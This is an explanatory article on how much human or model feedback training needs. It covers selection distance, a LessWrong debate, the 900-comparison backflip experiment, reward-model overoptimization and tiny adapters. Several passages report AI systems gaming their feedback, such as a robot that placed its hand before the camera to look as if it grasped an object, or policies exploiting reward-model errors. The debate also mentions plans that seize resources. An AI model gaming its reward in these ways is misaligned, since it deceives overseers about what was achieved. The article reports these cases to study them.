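The distances so far are for a single prompt, and they add up when a model answers several prompts separately. Suppose a model answers in French once in 1,024 replies, whatever the question, and the judge wants French every time. The distance is 10 bits for one prompt and 10,000 bits for 1,000 prompts. This total is correct as a description of behaviour, since the starting policy would have produced 1,000 French replies in a row only once in 2^10,000 tries.

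This figure is far too high as an estimate of what the model has to learn. If one feature inside the network determines the language of every reply, changing that feature changes the replies to all 1,000 prompts together, so the model doesn't have to learn the judge's preference for French separately for each prompt. If French is one of 1,024 equally likely styles the judge might have wanted, identifying it takes 10 bits, whether there are 1,000 prompts or a million.

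Sometimes the sum is wrong even as a description of behaviour. If the model chooses a language at the start of a conversation and keeps to it, a conversation of 1,000 French replies has a starting probability of 1/1,024, so the distance for the whole conversation is 10 bits. Adding up the distances for each reply would count the same choice 1,000 times.

A shared feature also reduces the number of attempts needed. One attempt at each of 1,000 prompts has a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one French reply, and that single success can help with all the other prompts. If the prompts had asked for 1,000 unrelated facts, each of which the model got right once in 1,024 attempts, a success on one would not help with the others, and the 10,000 bits would be a fair estimate of the feedback needed. Most real targets presumably lie between a language and a list of facts. A trainer can estimate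 where a target lies by testing the model on prompts left out of training.

### What one bit can unlock

In the French example, a small amount of feedback produces a very large change in behaviour. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether there is any limit to this, and specifically how many extra bits of optimisation a system can gain by observing one more bit of information.

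In his setup, a system receives a random goal, observes something about its surroundings, and then acts to produce an outcome. The bits of optimisation are the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by looking at the outcome. He conjectured that observing k extra bits could add at most k bits of optimisation. This holds in the simplest case, where the outcome is 1 if the action and a hidden coin differ and 0 if they match. A system that can't see the coin achieves zero bits of optimisation, and seeing it adds one bit.

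Wentworth then found a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who guesses gets through once in 2⁵⁰ tries, and so controls an average of about a billionth of a bit. A sender who has seen the password controls a million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore multiply the sender's control by 2⁵⁰, doubling it for each bit observed.

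Someone who set out to disprove this answer accepted it with conditions, because the sender needs to know more than the password. Their reply describes a world as a tape of N bits that changes according to fixed rules, built from simple logic operations that never destroy information. To use a lock in this world, the sender has to know which bits the rules act on, and each bit's address takes log₂ N bits to write down. The simplest lock checks whether two bits match and, if they do, swaps two others, which takes three operations with three addresses each. On a tape of a million bits, each address takes about 20 bits, so the sender needs about 180 bits of knowledge about the rules to control a single bit.

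Regular rules take far fewer bits to know. With a more powerful operation that takes four addresses, a lock for a 1,000-bit message would take 80,000 bits to write out in full, but takes about 90 as a loop. According to the reply, this gives reason to doubt that any strict law relates knowledge to control, and a few bits can have enormous effects only where the world is already set up for them.

The counting bound still applies. Wentworth's sender knows the goal but not the password, whereas a learner under selection feedback doesn't know the goal, and its behaviour can't reflect more bits about the judge's wishes than the verdicts supplied. But ten verdicts could in principle switch on a behaviour that would take millions of bits to describe, if the model can already produce it. For a language model, pretraining would have built both that behaviour and the mechanism that switches it on.

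### Whether recognising success is enough to reach it

A judge can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce one. Two users of the online forum LessWrong, jsteinhardt and habryka, disagreed about whether that is enough to train a model to give good answers. They were discussing an argument that most plans for doing something very hard, such as curing cancer, would involve seizing resources in ways that are bad for people, so anyone who asked a machine for plans would have to reject a vast number before finding a good one.

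jsteinhardt, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, questioned why it matters whether good plans make up 1 per cent of the total or 0.00000001 per cent. In bits, the difference is between 7 and 33, which didn't look like a difference in kind. The proposal was to train a network to imitate human judgements of plans and then use reinforcement learning to find plans that the network approves of. jsteinhardt thought that existing versions of this technique could easily supply 33 bits.

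habryka replied that judging one plan might take ten hours of thought. Seeing a single good plan would take 10⁸ attempts, and so around 100,000 years of judging. With nothing to approve before then, the learner would have no signal to work from.

The arithmetic on the two sides doesn't quite match. One success in 10⁸ is 26.6 bits, while 0.00000001 per cent is one in 10¹⁰, or 33.2 bits. At ten hours each, 10⁸ judgements would take about 114,000 years, and 10¹⁰ about 11 million. The correction strengthens habryka's point, since getting 33 bits of selection is hopeless if the judge can only approve or reject whole plans.

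jsteinhardt answered that the signal would not be so bare. People could compare two bad plans and say which was better, as they did when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They could also point to the part of a plan that they objected to. habryka granted that this would help but called it a considerable change to the problem, and still doubted that anyone could get 33 bits out of the system in a reasonable time at ten hours per judgement.

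By then neither side still estimated 33 bits. The defender of the method had called that figure "way too optimistic" and put the requirement at between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, with 50 per cent confidence. How large a concession this was depends on whether the bits measure selection distance or feedback information. If a good plan were 1,000 bits away in selection distance, the starting policy would produce one in every 2^1,000 attempts, which is too many to wait for. If people instead had to supply 1,000 bits of feedback information, 1,000 well-chosen comparisons might be enough. At ten hours per comparison and 2,000 working hours a year, that is five person-years of work. The upper estimate of 100,000 bits would take 500 person-years, which a large organisation could afford.

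Under the proposal, a reward model would judge most attempts, so people would not have to spend ten hours on each one. However, the reward model would have learned from comparisons between bad plans, because nobody would have seen a good one. It would have to extrapolate correctly from "less bad" to "good", over a range where no human had checked its judgments.

Another participant objected that the judge might approve bad plans by mistake. Suppose that one plan in 10¹⁰ is good, and that the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a million. For every good plan the judge approves, there are then about 10,000 bad ones, and further selection by the same judge can't separate them. The judge can make good plans at most a million times more common, which is about 20 bits of selection. jsteinhardt replied that people can check their answers twice and combine several sources of information. If a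 second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, only one bad plan in 10¹² would get through, and approved good plans would outnumber approved bad ones by about 100 to 1. The objector answered that the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a plan that is subtly harmful enough to fool one careful reader seems quite likely to fool the next.

### Hash functions and backflips

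habryka's clearest counterexample was a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a string of fixed length and that is extremely hard to run backwards. Anyone can check in an instant whether a guessed input gives the right string. But an input that differs from the right one in a single character gives a completely different string, so a near miss looks exactly like any other failure. Comparisons don't help, because an output that resembles the target string is no sign that the input was close. For a good hash with a 256-bit output, the only known general method is to keep guessing, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

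In a backflip, by contrast, a robot that leaves the ground has done better than one that lies still, and one that gets halfway round has done better again. Small changes to the policy produce small changes in the movement that people can see, so each comparison gives the learner a direction for improvement. A complete backflip may be extremely improbable under the starting policy, but this matters little because training doesn't depend on one happening by chance.

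The bit counts suggest the wrong reasons for why one case fails and the other succeeds. If only one input gives the target string, the string already determines that input, so the learner has all the information the judge has but lacks a fast way to compute the answer. Before bringing up hash functions, habryka had likened the dispute to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. jsteinhardt rejected that analogy because the dispute was about getting a statistical signal rather than about computation, and because intuitions about worst-case hardness had misled people about neural networks before. Training a neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet it usually works in practice.

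Each commenter's final claim was narrower than the one the other had been attacking. jsteinhardt claimed only that being able to distinguish good answers is usually enough for problems "of the sort you would come across in ML" (machine learning), given enough engineering work. habryka accepted that it is enough for many problems, but doubted that it is enough for finding safe plans for very hard goals. The examples included a self-driving car that never has an accident and a novel as good as Harry Potter, both of which are easy to recognise and hard to produce.

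habryka also gave the example of a Go program that loses 99.999 per cent of its games to an expert program. The comment describes the gap as "only 33 bits", but one win in 100,000 is 16.6 bits, and the minimum distance to winning half the time is only 7.3. Even so, habryka is right that the gap could be very hard to close. Some of the rare wins may be due to the opponent's blunders, which the program can't arrange to happen again. And to play in the way that leads to a win, the program has to judge in each position which moves improve its chances. That judgement is most of what it means to be good at Go. A policy that wins can be a short distance away, as the divergence measures it, while the network has no quick way to compute it.

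### Rare targets and coverage

Theorists call the probability that a starting policy gives to good answers its coverage. Poor coverage limits learning from whole-answer verdicts under every possible training method. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and no answer satisfies two of them. Until the first success, every verdict is no, so the learner makes the same sequence of attempts whichever target is correct. In n attempts it can try at most n targets, so its chance of success is at most n/M.

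A starting policy helps by making some targets more probable than others, so that the learner tries the more promising ones first. If the policy gives the right answer a probability of p, then n independent attempts have at most an n × p chance of including it. With p = 10⁻⁸, a million attempts have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

A learner may need many attempts to cover even a small average selection distance. Suppose a model always passes 999 problems out of 1,000 and passes the last one on average once in 2⁴⁰ attempts. Its average pass rate is 99.9 per cent, and its average distance from perfect performance is 0.04 bits per problem. But the average wait for a success is about a billion attempts per problem, nearly all of them on the last one. The distance averages log₂(1/p) over the problems, while the wait averages 1/p, so a single very hard problem can dominate the average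 wait while barely changing the average distance.

Coverage also depends on whether the attempts differ. Suppose one idea in 100 solves a programming problem. If the model picks a new idea each time, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of success. If it settles on one idea and rewords the program 100 times, the chance is still about 1 per cent. In experiments where language models sketched a solution before writing the code, the chance of passing with a given sketch tended to be close to either 0 or 100 per cent, so success depended mostly on the sketch. For problems like these, trainers get better coverage from varied ideas than from more attempts at the same one.

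Coverage falls quickly as tasks get longer, but small improvements at each step can restore it just as quickly. A model that gets each of 1,000 steps right 99 per cent of the time completes the whole task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At the lower accuracy, the model is 14.5 bits from certain success, or about 0.0145 bits per step. If the same few habits cause most of the mistakes, shorter tasks of the same kind would reveal them. A model trained on 100-step tasks would start with a pass rate of 37 per cent, whereas on the full task it would need about 23,000 attempts on average to get its first approval.

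If the task has no shorter or easier version, the trainer can give the learner a worked example of success. The learner would otherwise need 1/p attempts on average to see one, but the effort of writing the example doesn't depend on p. However, someone has to be able to write it, and nobody could write one for the plans that jsteinhardt and habryka were arguing about.

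## Experiments that count human judgements

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, starting from an untrained network that moved the joints more or less at random. They also counted the judgements needed for other tasks. Researchers have since made similar counts for language models, usually with another model as the judge.

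### The 900-comparison backflip

Three processes ran at the same time. The policy controlled the robot in a physics simulator, and a policy gradient method adjusted the policy to get higher scores from a reward model. The program showed a person pairs of clips from the robot's recent movements, and the person picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model kept training on all the answers so far. Each clip lasted about a second and a half, and people took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair.

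The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the robot leaves the ground and tips backwards. The person doesn't say which moments made the difference, but training adjusts the scores until the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. After enough comparisons, the model can score movements that no person has seen.

According to OpenAI, the person spent less than an hour on the task, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. The person compared 900 pairs of clips, which add up to about 45 minutes of footage, and so saw roughly 1 per cent of the robot's practice.

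The comparisons only had to convey what counts as a backflip, because the robot learned how its body responds to its motors by trial and error in the simulator. OpenAI also published a reward function that its researchers wrote by hand in two hours, which produced a less elegant backflip. This function multiplies the robot's backward roll by a sum that includes its height. Written as one line of code, it takes about 70 characters, or less than 600 bits as ordinary text, so 900 comparisons were not a small amount of feedback for a goal of this size.

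The often-quoted figure of "900 bits" is only approximate. Raters could also answer "tie", which the researchers treated as even odds when training the reward model, or "can't tell", which they discarded. An answer with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits, so 900 of them carry at most about 1,430. But the researchers also built into the reward model an assumption that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If raters did, 5 per cent of left-or-right choices would be wrong, and 900 of them would carry at most about 640 bits.

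Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that the policy could have learned from without a judge. Simulators often end an attempt when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. The researchers replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden true reward, and in Atari games they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### Other robot tasks and Atari games

On eight standard robot tasks, the method performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. When a program used the true reward to answer 1,400 comparisons, the method did slightly better than training on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigned reward to movements that usually lead to success, so the policy received reward before it succeeded.

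Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. But people did better than the program with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The researchers supplied that hint, and the count of 700 comparisons doesn't include the information in it.

The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and 1,300 to teach an agent in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. They judged the clips for these tasks and the backflips themselves. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged most of the standard tasks.

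Atari games took more feedback, 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to training on the real score, while in Space Invaders and Breakout the agent improved a great deal but never matched it. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one that learned from the real score.

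Each Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and the judged clips covered at most 275,000 of them, or about half a per cent. The researchers estimated that five hours of judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. Halving the number of comparisons would therefore have saved only about $18 per game, and they concluded that reducing feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns.

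### What a reward model adds

A reward model saves work because people don't have to repeat the same judgement. If they have shown in several ways that they prefer the robot upright, the model can apply that preference to every later attempt. It can't add information about what the judge wants, since its scores are computed only from the judge's answers and whatever the network contained before training.

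How much a reward model can learn from a given number of answers depends on what it starts with. The reward model for the robot tasks was a small untrained network that received the robot's positions and speeds directly. Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, which already distinguishes polite replies from rude ones and formal from casual, so the comparisons mainly have to establish which of these distinctions matter to the judge.

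*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each person's taste as a mixture of components that all users share, so a new user's answers only have to determine the mixture. With fewer than 10 answers, this method predicted the user's choices 10 to 15 per cent better than a single reward model for everybody, by a standard measure of ranking accuracy. A separate reward model for each user did poorly because it had to learn everything from that user's answers. Ten choices between two options can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, so they can be enough only if earlier users have already supplied the components.

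A reward model also scores some behaviour too highly, and training pushes the policy towards that behaviour. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The agent couldn't yet play when the clips were recorded, so they contained little evidence of what good play looks like. In the main experiments, the researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate.

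Fresh comparisons don't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the reward model. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers had to add lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward model errors in language models. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of the true judge and trained other reward models on 90,000 examples. As selection moved the policy further from its starting point, the score from the trained reward models kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the gold score peaked, and the peak shifted predictably with larger reward models.

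More comparisons raise the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used each resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The peak score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40 per cent. The plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact curve is uncertain. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly (R² of 0.571).

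On such a flat curve, a small improvement in the method can look like a large saving in data. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the peak gain by about 11 per cent, so a method that did 11 per cent better with the same data could be described as needing a tenth of the feedback.

### A tenfold saving with a language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest measured reduction in feedback. The team started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation, and held out another 2,000 for tuning and evaluation.

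A reward model judged the responses in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. It scored two responses, turned the difference into a probability, and used that probability to choose one at random. Its choice between nearly equal responses was therefore nearly random, as a person's might be. The same reward model measured the outcome as a win rate, the average probability that it would choose the trained model's response over the starting model's.

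The researchers compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collected all the choices on responses from the starting policy, then fitted a reward model, and only then trained the policy.
- Periodic training stopped after every 25,600 choices, trained a new reward model and policy on everything collected so far, and used the new policy to write the next responses.
- Online training adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.
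- Information-directed exploration did the same as online training, but also estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used the estimate to choose which responses to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. It depended on three additions to earlier methods.

One was a small change to the training signal. If the reward model gives response A an 80 per cent chance of beating response B, the basic rule pushes A up with a strength of 0.3 and B down with the same strength. Earlier online methods that worked this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With a nudge of 0.05, A would get 0.35 and B −0.25. A plausible reason this helps is that a response's probability can keep falling towards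 zero, and the lost probability can shift to any other text, including nonsense. The nudge makes training push the model's own responses up more strongly than down. Training more slowly or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

To measure the reward model's uncertainty, the researchers also attached 100 small predictors to it, each the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training brings the predictors into agreement where there are plenty of choices to learn from, but the fixed random networks keep their predictions different on unfamiliar responses. The predictors added less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

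The algorithm then used these predictors to choose which responses the judge compared. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the judge saw the pair on which the predictors disagreed most. Disagreement is a better guide than predicted odds near 50 per cent. If all 100 predictors give even odds because two responses are equally good, the judge's choice is random, and the algorithm skips the pair. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The algorithm rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

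Here too, most of the judgements came from the reward model. For each choice by the judge, the online method generated 32 responses, 16 to the prompt the judge saw and 16 to another prompt the judge didn't see. At that rate, 20,000 choices correspond to 640,000 responses, of which the judge sees 40,000.

The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, the weakest of the four algorithms. Offline training has the same fault as the Pong experiment, because its reward model is never trained on responses better than the starting policy's. Developers already avoid this by collecting judgements in rounds. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The saving over a method that collects judgements in rounds would be smaller.

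Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm, with a million choices, would match offline training with a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to each method's win rates. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many choices as its data cover. The projection implies that each time the new algorithm doubles its choices, the offline method has to multiply its own by about 4.5 to match it. If that factor were 3.7, the gain at a million choices would be about 320 times.

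Using a reward model as the judge also limits what the result can establish. A single reward model gives consistent judgements, apart from the random draw, while human raters disagree with each other. Because the same model supplied the feedback and scored the outcome, a policy that learned to exploit the model's errors would have had a higher win rate. The researchers reported no separate tests of general ability.

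### Choosing which pairs to judge

In simple cases, theory predicts that choosing which questions to ask greatly reduces the number needed. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describes a learner that has to find the boundary between two categories. Its error shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ with n well-chosen examples and like 1/n with random ones, so reaching an error of one in a thousand takes about ten chosen examples or a thousand random ones. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that many methods borrow their rules for choosing questions from other statistical problems. They prove a limit on how many comparisons a rule designed for preferences needs, and in tests on real preference data such a rule also needed fewer comparisons.

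Experiments with neural networks have given less consistent results. Christiano and colleagues picked the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing which pairs of responses to compare. The researchers collected responses from 30 open-weight language models and had a large language model judge them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Two new selection methods, which chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection with 60,000.

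Choosing the most uncertain pairs did worse than choosing at random. It raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.506 by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and about 0.12 for the two new methods. DPO trains the policy on the text of the preferred response as well as on the verdict, and here other models had written that text, some of them much more capable than the one in training. This may explain why pairs with a large predicted gap were useful even though their verdicts were easy to guess.

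The strongest sign of this is a method in the same comparison that used no verdicts. It paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed the larger model's response was better. This raised the average by 0.137, the most of any method, though the lead came from a single benchmark. The same pairs were the worst for training a reward model, and they worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. Reward models, which learn to predict the judge, needed more verdicts. Melikidze and colleagues found that they took about 40,000 pairs to match the results of a full standard dataset.

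Choosing pairs may not help when the policy writes all the responses itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage over random pairs. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The paper suggests that a pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any sample of its responses will do.

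Their result doesn't directly contradict DeepMind's. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts on which the policy's output varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in reward, as implied by the policy's own probabilities. They had no separate reward model and no measure of its uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues also tried methods without a reward model but could not make them competitive. The benefit of choosing pairs may depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, or it may appear only on a larger and more varied set of prompts.

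Oh and colleagues also checked whether a higher win rate meant a better model. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90 per cent of comparisons against their starting point while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. For the smallest Gemma model, choosing pairs prevented some of these drops in accuracy.

### The counts side by side

The upper limits in this table allow 1.58 bits per comparison where the judge could declare a tie, and one bit elsewhere.

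| Experiment | Judge | Judgements | Upper limit in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip (Christiano and colleagues) | Researchers | 900 | 1,430 | Consistent backflips |
| Driving level with other cars (Christiano and colleagues) | Researchers | 1,300 | 2,060 | Stayed level for much of the game |
| Standard robot tasks (Christiano and colleagues) | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | 1,110 | Close to training on the true reward |
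| Atari games (Christiano and colleagues) | Contractors | 5,500 per game | 8,720 | From failure to better than the real score |
| One new user's taste (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*) | The user | Under 10 | Under 10 | Better predictions than one model for all users |
| Gemma, information-directed (Asghari and colleagues) | Reward model | Under 20,000 | Under 20,000 | Matched the offline method |
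| Gemma, offline (Asghari and colleagues) | Reward model | 200,000 | 200,000 | The win rate to match |
| Pairs with large gaps (Melikidze and colleagues) | Language model | 5,000 to 10,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | Better than 60,000 random pairs |
| Large model against small (Melikidze and colleagues) | None | 0 | 0 | Highest average benchmark score |

The number of judgements needed doesn't depend only on how hard the skill is. An untrained network learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, while a language model that could already write fluently took up to 20,000 from a simulated judge to reach its target. The backflip had a single goal that can be written in one line of code, and the robot could practise for as long as it needed. The simulated judge's preferences covered everything from summaries to mathematics, and its choice between two similar responses was nearly random.

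Commercial developers mostly keep their counts of human judgements secret. Lambert says that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that nobody outside the companies knows how they split the judging for their latest models between humans and AI. Some raters use an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer one response over another. Each rating could carry up to 3 bits, but developers have commonly kept only which response the rater preferred before training the reward model.

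## Experiments that measure how small the learned change can be

The number of judgements used in training measures how much feedback the model received, but not how much it retained. To measure what it retained, a trainer can freeze the original network and train only an adapter, then repeat with smaller adapters until the model no longer improves. The smallest adapter that still produces the improvement gives an upper limit on the size of the learned change.

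We learn less when training fails than when it works. If training works with 100 numbers of 16 bits each, 1,600 bits are enough to store the change. If it fails with 50 numbers, a different 50 might still have worked, or the same 50 with better training settings.

### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another as text passes through the network. The usual small adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

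W' = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the adapter can detect one pattern in the layer's input and add a proportional amount of one pattern to its output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared LoRA with training all the weights. For reinforcement learning, they used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They avoided Qwen models for the main comparison because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Even at rank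 1, the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training, as far as they could tell given the noise.

They had expected this from counting bits. Like the earlier example, the MATH run used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its verdicts could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the most the feedback could supply.

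In supervised fine-tuning, the smaller adapters ran out of capacity. They learned as fast as full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. The experiments could therefore detect a shortage of capacity, and none appeared in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines got similar results with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, where models learned to backtrack and check their work under both adapter and full training. The company also predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million attempts.

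An adapter's performance also depends on which of the model's matrices it modifies. Attention matrices move information between positions in the text, while MLP matrices process each position separately. In a supervised test, an adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP matrices. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning.

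Hugging Face has reproduced part of the Thinking Machines result. In a 500-step run with its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 model, average reward followed the same curve with a rank-1 adapter as with full training. This was reward on the training problems, so the comparison doesn't cover performance on new ones.

An adapter can also copy a change that full training has already made. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices matched the accuracy of four models trained by reinforcement learning, using only 100 problems and less than 0.5% as many parameters as the full model. But the adapters learned by imitating a trained model, which gave them much more information than verdicts would have.

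The smallest LoRA adapter, at rank 1, still has 3 million trainable parameters, far more than the information in the selection feedback could determine. Measuring how small the learned change can be therefore requires a type of adapter with fewer parameters.

### How TinyLoRA works

Morris and colleagues designed an adapter, TinyLoRA, that can shrink to a single number. It changes a weight matrix according to

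W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels, each with an input pattern (in V), a strength (in Σ) and an output pattern (in U). TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest channels and lets the adapter remix them, so that the input pattern of one can drive the output pattern of the other. A complete remix of two channels would take four numbers. TinyLoRA instead fills each two-by-two matrix P with fixed random numbers and trains only the multipliers v, which many matrices can share.

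Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 28 layers with seven suitable matrices in each, or 196 in all. The figure of 13 trained numbers is consistent with each group of up to 16 matrices sharing one multiplier. In that arrangement, training sets the 13 multipliers, and each one changes all the matrices in its group along random directions fixed in advance.

### The results with 13 numbers

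Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train the instruction-following version of a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. According to the text of their paper, accuracy started at 76 per cent. Training a single parameter raised it by about 4 points, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised it to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

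The paper's main results table gives a different starting score for the same model on GSM8K, 88.2 per cent. In that table, the model is trained on harder problems from MATH, and changing 13 numbers raises its GSM8K score to 91.8 per cent, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15.

The table takes its starting scores from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the two evaluations may have used different prompts or read the answers differently. If that accounts for the 12-point difference, much of the 15-point gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Alternatively, the 76 may belong to the 3-billion-parameter version, which the table lists with a starting score of exactly 76.0. In that case, the 13 numbers would have added about 3 points, and supervised fine-tuning at the same size would have made the model worse.

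GSM8K was already nearly solved, so harder tests are more informative. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and problems from the AIME competition, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Starting model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | Larger adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
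| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

Training just 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-parameter instruction model two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave it 87 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model got only 29 per cent of its full gain from 16 numbers. Morris and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 instruction models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95 per cent of the best performance. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. Factors other than size also matter, since the mathematics version of the 7-billion model got just 29 per cent of its full gain from 196 numbers.

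The first and last columns come from the earlier paper, and the adapter scores come from Morris and colleagues' own measurements, so any difference in procedure would distort the fractions. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring every model the same way before and after training. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, even a full-sized LoRA adapter raised the 7-billion-parameter instruction model's score by only 2.9 points, whereas the earlier paper's scores imply a gain of 13.6 points from full training. Kulkarni and colleagues stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens, against 3,072 in the other experiment, so their models had less room to improve by reasoning for longer. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on how much the instruction model had to learn.

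### 90,000 verdicts and 208 bits

The GSM8K training set has 7,500 problems. Morris and colleagues went through the set three times, and the model attempted each problem four times per pass, which makes 90,000 graded attempts. The 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 208 bits. Training therefore used about 433 graded attempts for each bit those numbers could hold.

The 12 verdicts on each problem carry at most log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, by the logarithmic rule for repeated attempts, or about 28,000 bits for the whole set. The trained model could store less than 1 per cent of that. Most of the rest would have been about the answers to individual problems, which don't help with other problems.

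A trainer could not set the parameters from only 208 verdicts, because a slight change to one parameter might raise the pass rate only from 80 to 81 per cent. Telling those rates apart reliably takes thousands of attempts at each setting, since nearly all the variation between verdicts comes from chance differences in the problems the model gets and the answers it writes.

Some of the 90,000 may still have been unnecessary. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which estimates a curve from the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. They tested each adapter setting with one attempt at each of 256 problems and gave the optimiser only the number of correct answers. With up to four trained numbers, and averaged over four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, compared with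 101,000 in a typical GRPO run.

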